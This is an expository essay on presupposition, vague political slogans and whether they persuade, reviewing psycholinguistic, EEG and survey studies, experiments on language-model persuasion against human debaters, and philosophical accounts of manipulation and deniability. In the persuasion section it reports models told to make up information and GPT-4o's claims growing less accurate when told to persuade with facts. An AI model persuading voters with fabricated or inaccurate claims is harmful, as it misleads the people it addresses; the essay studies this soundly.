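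Giunta and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They showed 86 Italian students a cartoon in which a cat makes trouble in a bathroom, then played recorded sentences and asked whether each was true or false, or whether they didn't know. One sentence, "The cat did not like the combs", falsely presupposed that there were combs in the cartoon, which contained toothbrushes but no combs. Another version asserted the error: "There were combs, and the cat didn't like them."

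A correct answer scored 1, "don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. When the error was in a definite description such as "the combs", the average score was about 0.3 lower than when the sentence asserted the error. Stressing the presupposed part aloud made little difference to this gap. Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about how to judge such a sentence. The cat did dislike something of that sort, so a listener who noticed the mistake could still have thought the main point was right.

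The test a week later avoids this difficulty because everyone heard the errors as plain assertions, such as "There were combs." Errors first heard in a time clause, such as "When the cat scratches its nose", still produced lower scores than errors first heard as assertions. The difference was 0.24 when the original sentence had not emphasised the clause (p = .02) and 0.22 when it had (p = .04). For definite descriptions, the type that Loftus used, the difference was 0.18 without emphasis (p = .09) and close to zero with emphasis.

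Giunta and colleagues suggest that accommodation may consist of two processes: going along with a claim for the sake of the conversation, and coming to believe it. Emphasis might prevent only the second, which would fit Stalnaker's distinction between acceptance and belief. But each participant heard only six of these false sentences, and the apparent difference between definite descriptions and time clauses was not itself significant, so the suggestion needs a larger test.

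People may also go along with presuppositions because objecting is awkward. It interrupts the conversation and challenges the speaker's right to take something for granted. This awkwardness should matter less to someone reading a poster alone, although Lombardi Vallauri has argued elsewhere that people who rarely object aloud stop bothering to object silently.

Even when people detect a false presupposition, they may take longer than they would to detect a false assertion. Lombardi Vallauri describes a 2016 experiment by Florian Schwarz in which people judged sentences about a picture they had just seen. They took longer to reject "The circle on the left was green", which presupposes that the circle exists, than to confirm it. They were equally quick to reject or confirm "There was a circle on the left that was green", which asserts that the circle exists. Nearly all their answers were correct,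 so people can spot false presuppositions when asked to check, but audiences at a rally are not asked to.

These experiments don't settle whether people overlook contentious presuppositions. A school bus in a street and combs in a bathroom are unremarkable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on presupposition reports that people readily accommodate this sort of information. A voter who thinks the country is doing well has much more reason to object to "regain" than a viewer of a cat cartoon has to object to "the combs".

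### The effort of taking something for granted

If people process presuppositions shallowly, we might expect their brains to do less work. Researchers have tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They look at responses to a word, such as the N400, a negative shift in voltage about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. The N400 tends to be larger when the word is harder to fit into its context.

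*Presupposition of new information as a pragmatic garden path* (Masia, Canal and colleagues, 2017) compared sentences that presupposed new information with sentences that asserted it. One text stated that human DNA includes genetic material from Neanderthals, who had populated Europe, and continued with either "The migration was confirmed by a very recent article" or "There was a migration, confirmed by a very recent article". The presupposing version produced the larger N400, which suggests that it took more effort to process.

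In a "pragmatic garden path", a phrase such as "the migration" leads readers to look for a migration they already know about. When they don't find one, they have to go back and add it to their picture of the situation.

Domaneschi, Canal and colleagues (2017) found two stages in accommodation, the process of taking on a presupposition that the text hasn't already introduced. An early brain response probably reflects the reader's search for something already known, and a later one, called the P600, probably reflects the reader updating their understanding of the situation. Definite descriptions took more effort at the early stage, and change-of-state verbs took more at the later one. The experiment compared presuppositions that the text had already introduced with ones it hadn't, so it shows that accommodation takes effort but not that presupposed claims take more effort to process than asserted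 ones.

Lombardi Vallauri, who co-wrote both EEG studies, acknowledges that he and his colleagues expected the opposite. He argues that the results are still compatible with the shallow-processing hypothesis, because the extra effort goes into accommodation rather than checking whether the claim is true. That effort might even use up attention people would otherwise use for checking. He adds that researchers have not yet found which brain responses correspond to epistemic vigilance.

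The reply is reasonable because working out what a sentence means is different from judging whether it is true. But it also undermines the argument from reading speed. If extra effort doesn't show that people are being vigilant, then the fact that they read vague texts quickly is weak evidence that they aren't.

The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. The hypothesis's defenders already take fast reading as a sign of shallow processing and slow rejection of false presuppositions as a sign that the falsehood is hard to see. If greater effort in the brain also counts as support, few results could count against the hypothesis. Researchers could test the reply by recording people's brain responses while they look for errors. If accommodation uses up attention, people should miss more errors in the sentences that produce larger responses.

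### Do readers notice what a political tweet presupposes?

In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues (2023) used material much closer to slogans, namely tweets by four Italian politicians (Luigi Di Maio, Giorgia Meloni, Matteo Salvini and Matteo Renzi). They edited the tweets lightly and removed the politicians' names as authors. Three of the four researchers also worked on the first comparison of politicians with ChatGPT.

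The tweets contained either a definite description, such as "the approval of the superbonus by the government", or the verb "continue". For each tweet, the researchers wrote a version that asserted the same content, such as "The government approved the superbonus". Right after reading a tweet, participants saw a statement of that content and rated how certain they were that the tweet had included it. The researchers analysed the answers of 117 people.

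The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how likely participants were to answer "certainly yes". This was the correct answer for all of these tweets.

| Trigger | Presupposed | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | 54% | 86% |
| "Continue" | 61% | 53% |

The result for definite descriptions fits the shallow-processing hypothesis, but the result for "continue" is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Masia and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to a verb because they have to imagine an event that was already going on. The position of the words may also matter, since all the definite descriptions were subjects before the verb, where readers expect familiar information, while "continue" came later, where they expect new information.

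The wording of the questions may also explain the results. For "continue", the statements added "in the past", which wasn't in the tweets, as in "Salvini attacked the politician in the past". Masia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have puzzled people who were looking for a word-for-word match. Looking for such a match could also have exaggerated the difference for definite descriptions, since a statement that the government approved the superbonus is closer in wording to the asserted version than to "the approval of the superbonus".

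If the difference between triggers is real, readers might be more likely to notice what ChatGPT's speeches take for granted, because those speeches rely more on change-of-state verbs than the politicians' do. But "continue" was the only change-of-state verb tested in the tweet experiment, and it is a standard trigger, whereas "build" and "defend" may not be. Participants also reported only whether the information was in the tweet, not whether they believed it.

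All these experiments used sentences written by people, either for the study or in real tweets. A reader sees the same words whoever wrote them, so the results should apply to a single model-written sentence with the same trigger. It is less clear whether they apply to a whole speech in which "protect", "build" and "reinforce" recur. The repetition might make readers skim, or it might make them notice the phrases and grow suspicious. Readers who know a machine wrote the speech may also be more critical from the start.

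## Do vague slogans persuade?

There is little direct evidence that vague slogans change people's minds. People rate some vague political statements as moderately persuasive, and in survey experiments candidates have not generally lost votes by being imprecise. But in the largest experiments on persuasion by language models, the models shifted opinions most when they made many specific claims.

These studies measured different things. Someone can call a slogan convincing without changing their opinion, or vote for a candidate without believing what the candidate implied. We can't infer any of these outcomes from the small differences in reading speed that Mannaioli and colleagues measured.

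### Slogans for a country that does not exist

*Political Bullshit Receptivity and its Correlates* (Gligorić, Feddes and Doosje, 2022) defines "political bullshit" as statements that aim to persuade voters but are "so vague and broad that they are essentially meaningless". In early 2020, the researchers asked 534 people in the United States, Serbia and the Netherlands how convincing they found five election slogans for an invented country called Gonfel, including "I believe in Gonfel!" and "For better and stronger Gonfel!" Participants had no party loyalties in Gonfel that could affect their ratings.

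Participants also rated how persuasive they found ten vague statements, such as "To politically lead the people means to always fight for them", and five plain factual ones, such as "The president and prime minister have important political functions". Before rating the slogans and statements, they read three election programmes that the researchers had written to be empty, and said how much they would support each one and how likely they would be to vote for the candidate.

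The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very").

| What participants rated | United States | Serbia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans (how convincing) | 2.47 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| Vague statements (how persuasive) | 3.14 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| Factual statements (how persuasive) | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| Empty programmes (support and likely vote) | 2.74 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

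The slogans scored below the midpoint of 3 in all three countries, so participants did not find them especially convincing. The vague statements scored higher than the factual ones in each country, but the gap was much larger in the United States (1.31 points) than in the Netherlands (0.51) or Serbia (0.36).

The gap is also hard to interpret. Telling people that presidents have important functions gives them no reason to support anything, so almost any political appeal should seem more persuasive. A specific promise, such as a free nursery place for every three-year-old, would have made a fairer comparison. Participants did rate three meaningful programmes by the same method, but the researchers included these only to disguise the empty ones and left them out of the analysis.

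These ratings don't show that anyone was persuaded. The researchers did not measure opinions before and after people read the slogans, and had no comparison group that read something else. A participant who called a statement persuasive may also have meant that it would work on other people. The question about voting for the candidate is closer to what matters in an election, but a vote in Gonfel has no consequences.

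The researchers mainly wanted to know whether some people consistently rate vague language higher than others do. People who liked the slogans also tended to like the vague statements (a correlation of .48 across the three countries) and, to a lesser extent, pretentious nonsense such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" (.28). Some participants rated everything highly, including the factual statements, but the correlations between the vague items remained after the researchers allowed for this.

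They also compared the ratings with how people voted. In the American sample, each extra point in a person's rating of the empty programmes was associated with about twice the odds of having voted for Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton in 2016. That comparison included only 20 Trump voters, and the votes were cast more than three years before anyone in the sample read about Gonfel, so the ratings can't have caused them. In Serbia, the ratings did not predict which party people had voted for. These correlations may be evidence about who likes vague language, but they don't show whether it persuades anyone.

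### Voters and imprecise candidates

Experiments can test how vagueness affects votes, because researchers decide which voters see a vague candidate. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling varied how precisely candidates stated their positions and asked people whom they would vote for. On average, imprecision did not drive voters away, and it sometimes attracted them.

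Imprecision helped more when voters knew the candidates' parties. Voters tended to assume that an imprecise candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about an imprecise opponent. Voters who were comfortable with risk or unsure of their own views also tended to favour imprecise candidates.

This fits the idea that listeners fill in a vague message with what they want to hear. But a slogan can be vaguer than an imprecise position. A candidate who wants taxes "somewhat lower" identifies an issue and a direction, while "a better future" identifies neither. The experiments also measured which candidate voters chose, not whether they believed a claim. A voter who picks an imprecise candidate from their own party may do so without changing their opinions.

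Voters can also interpret a vague statement in ways that hurt the candidate. In *Clear as Black and White* (2018), Piston, Krupnikov and colleagues found that racially prejudiced voters punished Black male candidates for ambiguous statements but did not punish white male candidates in the same way. The effect of vagueness therefore depends partly on what the audience already thinks of the speaker. A language model that gives every politician the same stock phrases may help some and harm others.

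### The Italian posters of 2006

For Italy's 2006 election, Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, put up posters with slogans such as "Inheritance tax again? No, thanks" and "Illegal immigrants at will? No, thanks". The slogans implied that the left would bring these things about. Lombardi Vallauri explains in *Quanto siamo liberi di scegliere* ("How free are we to choose") that someone who says "No, thanks, I don't feel like ice cream" implies that somebody was offering some. This kind of implication is called a conversational implicature. The phrase "at will" is also vague because the poster doesn't specify whose will.

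*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), a study of arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, describes what sounds like an experiment on these posters. Pastor and Oostdijk write that the posters' implied claims went "largely unchallenged by voters", whereas the same claims "provoked immediate resistance" when "pilot versions" stated them explicitly.

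They cite *Implicit argumentation and persuasion* (Lombardi Vallauri, Baranzini and colleagues, 2020) for this, but its abstract mentions no pilot test. It describes an analysis of propaganda and a way of measuring how much implicit content a text contains. Lombardi Vallauri discusses the resistance only as a hypothetical in *Quanto siamo liberi di scegliere*, where he argues that voters would have noticed that the claims were exaggerated or false if Forza Italia had stated them. His 2016 analysis of the posters makes a similar argument, also without data from voters. The "pilot versions" may therefore be a misreading of his thought experiment, and we shouldn't treat them as evidence unless somebody can produce the results.

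The thought experiment is plausible but not certain. Lombardi Vallauri thinks voters would have rejected the explicit claims because the left's programme did not include these measures. But the left won the election, and its government reintroduced an inheritance tax that October. Some voters might well have believed a poster that explicitly predicted the tax.

Some people challenged the posters. The blog post *Talking Back to Politicians* collects altered versions that readers sent to the website of the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Under "More taxes on your savings? No, thanks", someone had written "What savings?" On a poster about taxes on homes, someone replied "Let's tax yours", a reference to Berlusconi's villas.

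These jokes show that people can respond critically to a slogan, but neither contradicts what the posters implied about the left. "What savings?" implies that ordinary Italians have none, and "Let's tax yours" assumes that somebody will raise taxes. We can't tell from a few jokes how the undecided voters reacted. But the jokes suggest that we should ask people about the implied claim separately, because someone can mock a slogan and still accept what it implies.

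Lombardi Vallauri makes a similar argument about presupposition. At a rally in 2016, an Italian politician promised to "finally" give the city of Cuneo an identity, which presupposes that it had none. Lombardi Vallauri thinks the audience would have taken offence if the politician had said so directly, but that they probably didn't examine the presupposition, and that part of it stayed in their minds. Nobody appears to have checked this by asking the people of Cuneo.

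A less direct argument is that professional persuaders must have a reason to use so much implicit language. Coppola and colleagues compared small samples of Italian political tweets and news articles. Per 100,000 words, the tweets contained about 2,140 presuppositions and 1,165 vague expressions, while the articles contained 890 presuppositions and no vague expressions that the annotators considered manipulative. The news sample was only four articles, and Coppola and colleagues relied on earlier literature for the claim that implicit language persuades, rather than testing it.

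The frequent use of vague slogans is weak evidence that they persuade. Politicians may repeat stock phrases out of habit or to avoid a gaffe, and language models may copy what is typical of speeches.

### What makes a language model persuasive?

Evidence on persuasion by language models is much stronger, although it comes mostly from conversations rather than speeches. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured changes in agreement, rather than votes, by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

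The models received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were, for example, to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. The facts-and-evidence instruction worked best, shifting agreement by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Some instructions, including the one to use moral appeals, did worse than the basic one.

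To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (.87). Instructions that led to more claims also tended to persuade people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 with other instructions.

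This is good evidence that telling a model to provide facts makes it more persuasive, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves caused the increase, because the instruction could also have changed how confident or well organised the answers were. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was .76, but its 95% interval ran from .05 to .99.

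The researchers' other figures also suggest that claims may explain only part of the models' persuasiveness. In an average condition, the models made 5.6 claims and shifted agreement by 9.4 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the claims would account for only about 1.7 of those points. This calculation assumes that every claim adds the same amount, though the first few may well add more than the rest. But it suggests that a model may be able to persuade people with few checkable facts, perhaps by reasoning about fairness or answering an objection.

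A training method that the researchers tested supports the same conclusion. They trained a model to predict which reply would persuade a participant most, then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about a seventh of the gain. The rest presumably came from some other quality of the replies, but we don't know what. It could have been clearer arguments or a friendlier tone, and vaguer wording is also possible.

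Participants could reply to the model, which is not possible with a speech or a poster. The researchers also tested 200-word written messages, which are closer to a speech. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its messages, which implies that the messages shifted agreement by about 7 points. A short text by a language model can therefore change opinions without a conversation, but these messages argued for a particular policy position rather than for "a better future".

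### Models against champion debaters

Later experiments show more clearly how much the number of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had language models compete with human persuaders, including some who had reached at least the semifinals of major international debating competitions. Participants in the main experiments again rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation.

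The models wrote much longer messages than the debaters, almost instantly. The researchers therefore also tested a "constrained" AI, which had to keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and take about as long to write them. Some debaters returned for a second attempt after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

The table compares the four kinds of persuader. The figures marked "about" for the debaters' claims and the constrained AI's shift are calculated from other figures the researchers report.

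| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | about 37 | 13.9 |

The researchers conclude that the AI won because it could supply more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of words. When the researchers constrained the AI, participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each, but rated their enjoyment of the conversation and how well the AI understood them only 6 or 7 points lower.

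But the middle rows of the table don't fit this explanation very well. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, yet was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or adapted them better to the person they were talking to. A model that chose one strong fact might therefore do as well as one that listed three. The constraint also reduced both the length of the AI's messages and the number of claims in them, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

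In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI still had a 6-point advantage over them. However, people may describe their own methods inaccurately.

The researchers also tested whether emphatic language explained the AI's advantage. They counted "maximizers" and "boosters", words that strengthen a statement, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". The AI used fewer of these than the human persuaders did, and fewer hedges, such as "perhaps". Accounting for all three did not reduce its advantage. This result counts against the idea that the AI was more persuasive because it used rousing language, though emphasis isn't the same as vagueness.

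### Specific does not mean true

The success of specific claims doesn't mean that people examined them carefully. In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of .05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may judge a case's strength by the number of arguments, without weighing each one.

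In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts made it less accurate, with 62% of its claims rated accurate by fact-checking, compared with 78% under a different instruction. But inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

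Participants in these experiments often failed to recognise false claims that the model stated outright, which complicates the argument that vague and implied claims are dangerous because they escape checking. But a fact-checker can still look up a specific claim later.

The counts of checkable claims may also leave out claims that slogans only imply. If a model wrote "We must regain control of our borders", a fact-checker might find no claim to check, although "regain" presupposes that control was lost. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether presupposing a claim makes it more or less persuasive than stating it.

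### What might a slogan still achieve?

Changing someone's opinion in a long conversation differs from winning an election. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. A campaign can rarely get that much attention from an undecided voter, but it can show a slogan to many people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a slogan with a tiny effect on each person could still matter if enough people see it. These experiments did not test whether slogans have any effect.

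The effect of the conversations also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A slogan is easier to repeat than a list of 37 claims, which may help people remember it, but they can remember "For better and stronger Gonfel!" without being persuaded by it.

Campaigns also want supporters to act. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations full of information change people's attitudes more effectively than they move people to political action, and that the two effects can be unrelated. A slogan might therefore bring supporters to the polls without changing anyone's opinion. Their own experiment suggests that specific information helps prompt action, although it concerned charity rather than politics. Participants could give part of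 a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve, raised 21.3 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, while professional fundraisers raised only 6.6 pence more. The experiment didn't include an AI that made a vague appeal to "build a better future for children", so it can't show that the concrete facts made the difference.

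None of these experiments on language models directly compared a vague message with a specific one. Even conversations under the basic instruction included some checkable claims. In the shopping task by Liang and colleagues, empty rhetoric did not measurably worsen customers' choices, but the task did not test political opinions.

Research on city branding uses a design that would also work for political speeches. Participants see a vague and a precise version of a city's slogan and either choose between them or rate how much they like each one. The researchers shuffle the city names so that a city's reputation doesn't decide the answer. The abstract gives no results, and liking a slogan is closer to the Gonfel ratings than to a change of opinion.

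Researchers could have a model write two equally long versions of a politician's speech, one with stock phrases and the other with specific policies. They would measure readers' opinions before and after, and include a group that reads something unrelated. They would also need to ask about the implied claim separately from support for the politician. "Regain control of our destiny" might convince readers that the country has lost control without making them like the speaker, or the reverse.

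An experiment comparing vague slogans with specific promises would depend on which policies it used. A specific promise that nearly everyone likes should easily beat "a better future", while an unpopular one should lose to it. If vagueness works by letting each voter imagine their favourite policy, it should help most on issues that divide the audience, and especially with voters who already trust the speaker. A fair experiment would therefore need both popular and divisive policies, and politicians from more than one party.

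## When is a vague slogan manipulative, and who is responsible when a model writes it?

An experiment could show that the slogan "regain control of our destiny" changes people's minds, but not that it does so unfairly, since honest arguments change minds too. People who call a slogan manipulative may be objecting to how it works or to whom it serves. The difference matters when a language model wrote the slogan, because some definitions of manipulation require that somebody intended it.

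### Three tests of manipulation

The linguist Anne Reboul classifies persuasion by who benefits. As Garassino and colleagues describe her test, persuasion is cooperative if it benefits the speaker without leaving the hearer worse off. It is exploitative if the speaker benefits at the hearer's expense, and they call only this kind manipulation. By this test, we can't tell from the words alone whether "regain control of our destiny" is manipulative. It is if it wins votes for a government that leaves those voters poorer, but not if they end up richer, even if none of them noticed that "regain" presupposes a loss.

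This would make some honest arguments manipulative. A candidate may argue openly and honestly for a tax reform that later harms the people who voted for it. The candidate gained office at their expense, but hardly anyone would call the argument manipulative.

By Lombardi Vallauri's test, a slogan is manipulative when the speaker uses it to present disputable content as something everyone already accepts. "Regain control of our destiny" meets this test because "regain" takes for granted that we had control and lost it. An annotator can apply the test without knowing how anyone's life turned out.

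The corpus studies in effect use Lombardi Vallauri's test. In the GPT-4 study, Garassino and colleagues define potentially manipulative presuppositions partly in Reboul's terms, as communication that benefits the speaker and disadvantages the hearer. But the annotators looked for "ideologically loaded" content and did not assess whether it disadvantaged hearers, so their counts don't measure how often speeches were exploitative in Reboul's sense.

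Many philosophers instead ask how an influence affects a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, reviews several versions of this idea. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then almost nothing qualifies. A more promising version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Voters at a rally know that the politician wants their votes, but they may not notice that "regain" implies a claim about the past. They would notice it if they thought for a few seconds, but they may not have time to do that at a rally.

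The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers another version, in which manipulators use people's ability to reason against them. This fits the slogan well, because a listener who takes the loss of control for granted may think carefully about which party would best restore it and never ask whether the country lost it.

A slogan isn't manipulative just because it stirs people's feelings. According to the encyclopedia article, dressing up for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are also attempts at non-rational influence, and neither is obviously manipulative.

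The table shows how the three tests apply to voters who hear "regain control of our destiny" and vote for the speaker, assuming the speaker chose the wording for its effect.

| What happens to the voter | Speaker gains at hearer's expense | Disputable content presented as shared | Influence bypasses or subverts reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the implied loss and ends up worse off | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
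| Misses the implied loss and ends up better off | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Notices the implied loss, thinks it over, agrees, and ends up worse off | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Already believed in the loss for good reasons, and ends up better off | Not manipulative | Unclear | Not manipulative |

A voter who misses the claim but ends up better off is a problem for Reboul's test, because most people think that manipulating someone for their own good is still manipulation and needs a justification. Lombardi Vallauri's test has a different problem, the voter who already believed in the loss. At a rally of committed supporters, the loss may be common ground, although the rest of the country would dispute it. A television audience may then hear the same sentence without sharing that belief.

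The test of reasoning comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires evidence about what listeners noticed and thought. Lombardi Vallauri's test is practical for studying texts, as long as we remember that it only shows a text is "potentially" manipulative.

### Plausible deniability

Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, describes how speakers can convey a risky message and, if challenged, plausibly claim to have meant something else. In a standard example, a driver who has run a red light asks a police officer whether they can "take care of the ticket on the spot". A corrupt officer will take this as an offer of a bribe. If the officer is honest, the driver can claim to have been asking about paying the fine by card. The driver could not claim this after openly offering money to be let off.

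Lee and Pinker argue in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* that speakers hint at a claim instead of stating it when they can't tell whether a hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. A politician on television faces both kinds of hearer at once. Supporters may take "a Europe that listens" as an attack on Brussels, and if an interviewer objects, the politician can say it praised recent reforms.

It is harder to deny that "regain" implies a loss, although the speaker can keep changing what the country supposedly lost. Vagueness also lets a speaker claim a popular reading, as well as deny an unpopular one. D'Ambrosio's *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) describes speakers who leave several interpretations open, wait for the audience's reaction, and then commit to whichever suits them, which D'Ambrosio calls "pied piping". A candidate could talk about "our destiny" to a mixed audience and,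 if opponents of immigration applauded loudest, say afterwards that immigration was the point all along.

Speakers can make a similar move with generalisations about groups. Fus-Holmedal cites an argument by Langton, Haslanger and Anderson about the stereotype "Latinos are lazy". If a critic points to many hard-working Latinos, the speaker can retreat to the claim that Latinos merely tend to be lazy. If the critic then disputes the tendency, the speaker can say that most of them are lazy anyway. The critic therefore has to refute both claims, even though the speaker defends only one at a time.

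A denial needs a believable alternative interpretation. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that a denial makes hearers reconstruct the context in which they interpreted the words. Peet's *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* similarly argues that speakers can blame the audience for misjudging the context. The driver's excuse works only if the officer can imagine a card payment. The speech around a slogan normally limits the alternatives. A candidate who has just talked about immigration for ten minutes can't easily claim that "our destiny" meant interest rates. When a model writes a speech that mentions no policies, many more interpretations remain believable.

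Deniability can protect supporters as well as politicians, as Fus-Holmedal points out. Someone who shares the slogan online can say they only liked its patriotic tone.

A denial can work even when nobody believes it. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* argues that social norms can stop people from acknowledging what a speaker has done, whatever they privately think. For example, an interviewer who asks a candidate exactly who took the nation's destiny may seem pedantic or rude. Berstler told MIT News that in some established practices, such as open secrecy, deniability is "just a byproduct". Deniability may also be a byproduct when politicians choose slogans because they are short and popular.

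Deniability doesn't prove manipulation, since people often hint out of politeness. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield included deniable intentions in his definition of manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative even when the intention is obvious.

### In defence of vague slogans

In *Bad Language Makes Good Politics*, Gibbons explains why vague slogans make sense for a politician who wants to win. A precise commitment loses the votes of people who oppose it and gains few from people who don't care either way. Precision helps only when enough voters already agree. This argument shows only that vagueness serves the politician's aims, though some of those aims are legitimate. A slogan can rally supporters and get them to vote, and Gibbons grants that perhaps we shouldn't expect it to inform them as well.

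Vague slogans can also hold a coalition together. A party of free traders and protectionists can campaign for "a stronger economy" while it works out a policy both groups can accept. People often agree on an aim before they agree on how to achieve it, and stating the aim may help them start negotiating.

Vagueness also leaves a government room to respond to events. After a financial crisis, a leader who promised a particular budget may have to either break the promise or carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Gibbons gives the example of Israel, which deliberately leaves unclear whether it has nuclear weapons. This may deter attackers without openly admitting to a breach of non-proliferation law. One can object to that policy, but its purpose isn't to win an election.

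Finally, most people know a slogan when they hear one. The encyclopedia article suggests that some kinds of manipulation are not wrong at all in the right setting, such as playing on an audience's emotions in the theatre or misleading an opponent in a game. A rally might be another such setting. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", because much of it makes social life easier, for instance by calming someone's insecurities.

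Critics reply, with good reason, that a coalition that agrees only on a phrase may not agree on anything. The free traders and the protectionists can't both get what they voted for, and one group might have voted differently if it had known that. D'Ambrosio lists manufacturing "perceived agreement" among the purposes of manipulative vagueness. The vagueness that lets a government adapt to a crisis also lets it abandon its aims without anyone being able to show that it broke a promise.

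The comparison with theatre doesn't fully work either. Theatregoers choose to let a play move them, and they don't have to decide afterwards who should govern. Knowing that "a better future" is a slogan may stop voters from mistaking it for a plan, but the experiments in which people missed false presuppositions suggest that voters may still not notice that "regain" implies something was lost.

A defender could argue that speakers can't avoid presuppositions, so it is unfair to single out the ones in slogans. The encyclopedia article answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle ways of steering people's choices, with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a job rival out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, all speakers take things for granted, but that doesn't excuse one who deliberately uses a presupposition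 to avoid an argument.

Vague slogans can also fail to persuade. Gibbons notes that empty slogans frustrate some voters, and cites evidence that people who refuse to take sides on a controversy can seem untrustworthy.

Fus-Holmedal considers whether politicians should use deniable language for good causes, for instance by saying "Mexican immigrants are hardworking" to counter a hostile stereotype. The paper also gives reasons for caution. The philosopher Herman Cappelen thinks that exploiting the effects of words damages the honest exchange of ideas, even when the intentions are good. Experiments with children suggest that positive generalisations about a group can also encourage stereotypes.

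The defence is strong for slogans that state a vague aim, such as "a better future". It is weaker for "regain control of our destiny", because a coalition can share the aim of governing itself without assuming that someone or something ended its control.

### Who is the speaker?

The reply about the crowded train applies to someone who acts deliberately. It is hard to say who acted deliberately when ChatGPT wrote "regain control of our destiny" in Meloni's name. Meloni was not involved, and the researchers were collecting data rather than trying to win votes.

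The word "regain" presupposes a loss because of what it means, whether a person or a model writes the sentence. But Stalnaker's account of common ground is about what people treat as shared, and it is unclear whether a model treats anything as shared with an audience.

On Grice's account, a speaker who conversationally implicates something expects hearers to be able to work it out. If a model has no such expectation, it doesn't, strictly speaking, implicate a threat when it writes "defend our borders", although readers may still infer one. *A Theory of Manipulative Speech* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) defines manipulative speech as "covertly strategic speech", in which a speaker deliberately pursues their own goals at the audience's expense while taking steps to seem cooperative. By that definition, a model without intentions can't manipulate people, even if it misleads them.

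The simplest solution is to treat the person who publishes the text as the speaker, just as we hold politicians responsible for speeches that others wrote for them. The publisher may also have the intention that the model lacks. Suppose a candidate asks a model for three drafts and picks the one with "regain" because it makes the government sound guilty. That candidate intends to convey that something was lost. But a candidate who asks for "a rousing speech" and uses the first result intends to persuade people, though perhaps not of that claim.

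In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) define the term as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. Under this definition, the intent belongs to the people who spread the content, so the model doesn't need any. They also distinguish the leaders who direct such a campaign, the officials who authorise action and the followers who carry it out. The officials need only a message plausible enough to justify their decisions, even if they don't believe it, and a vague slogan about regaining control could serve that purpose.

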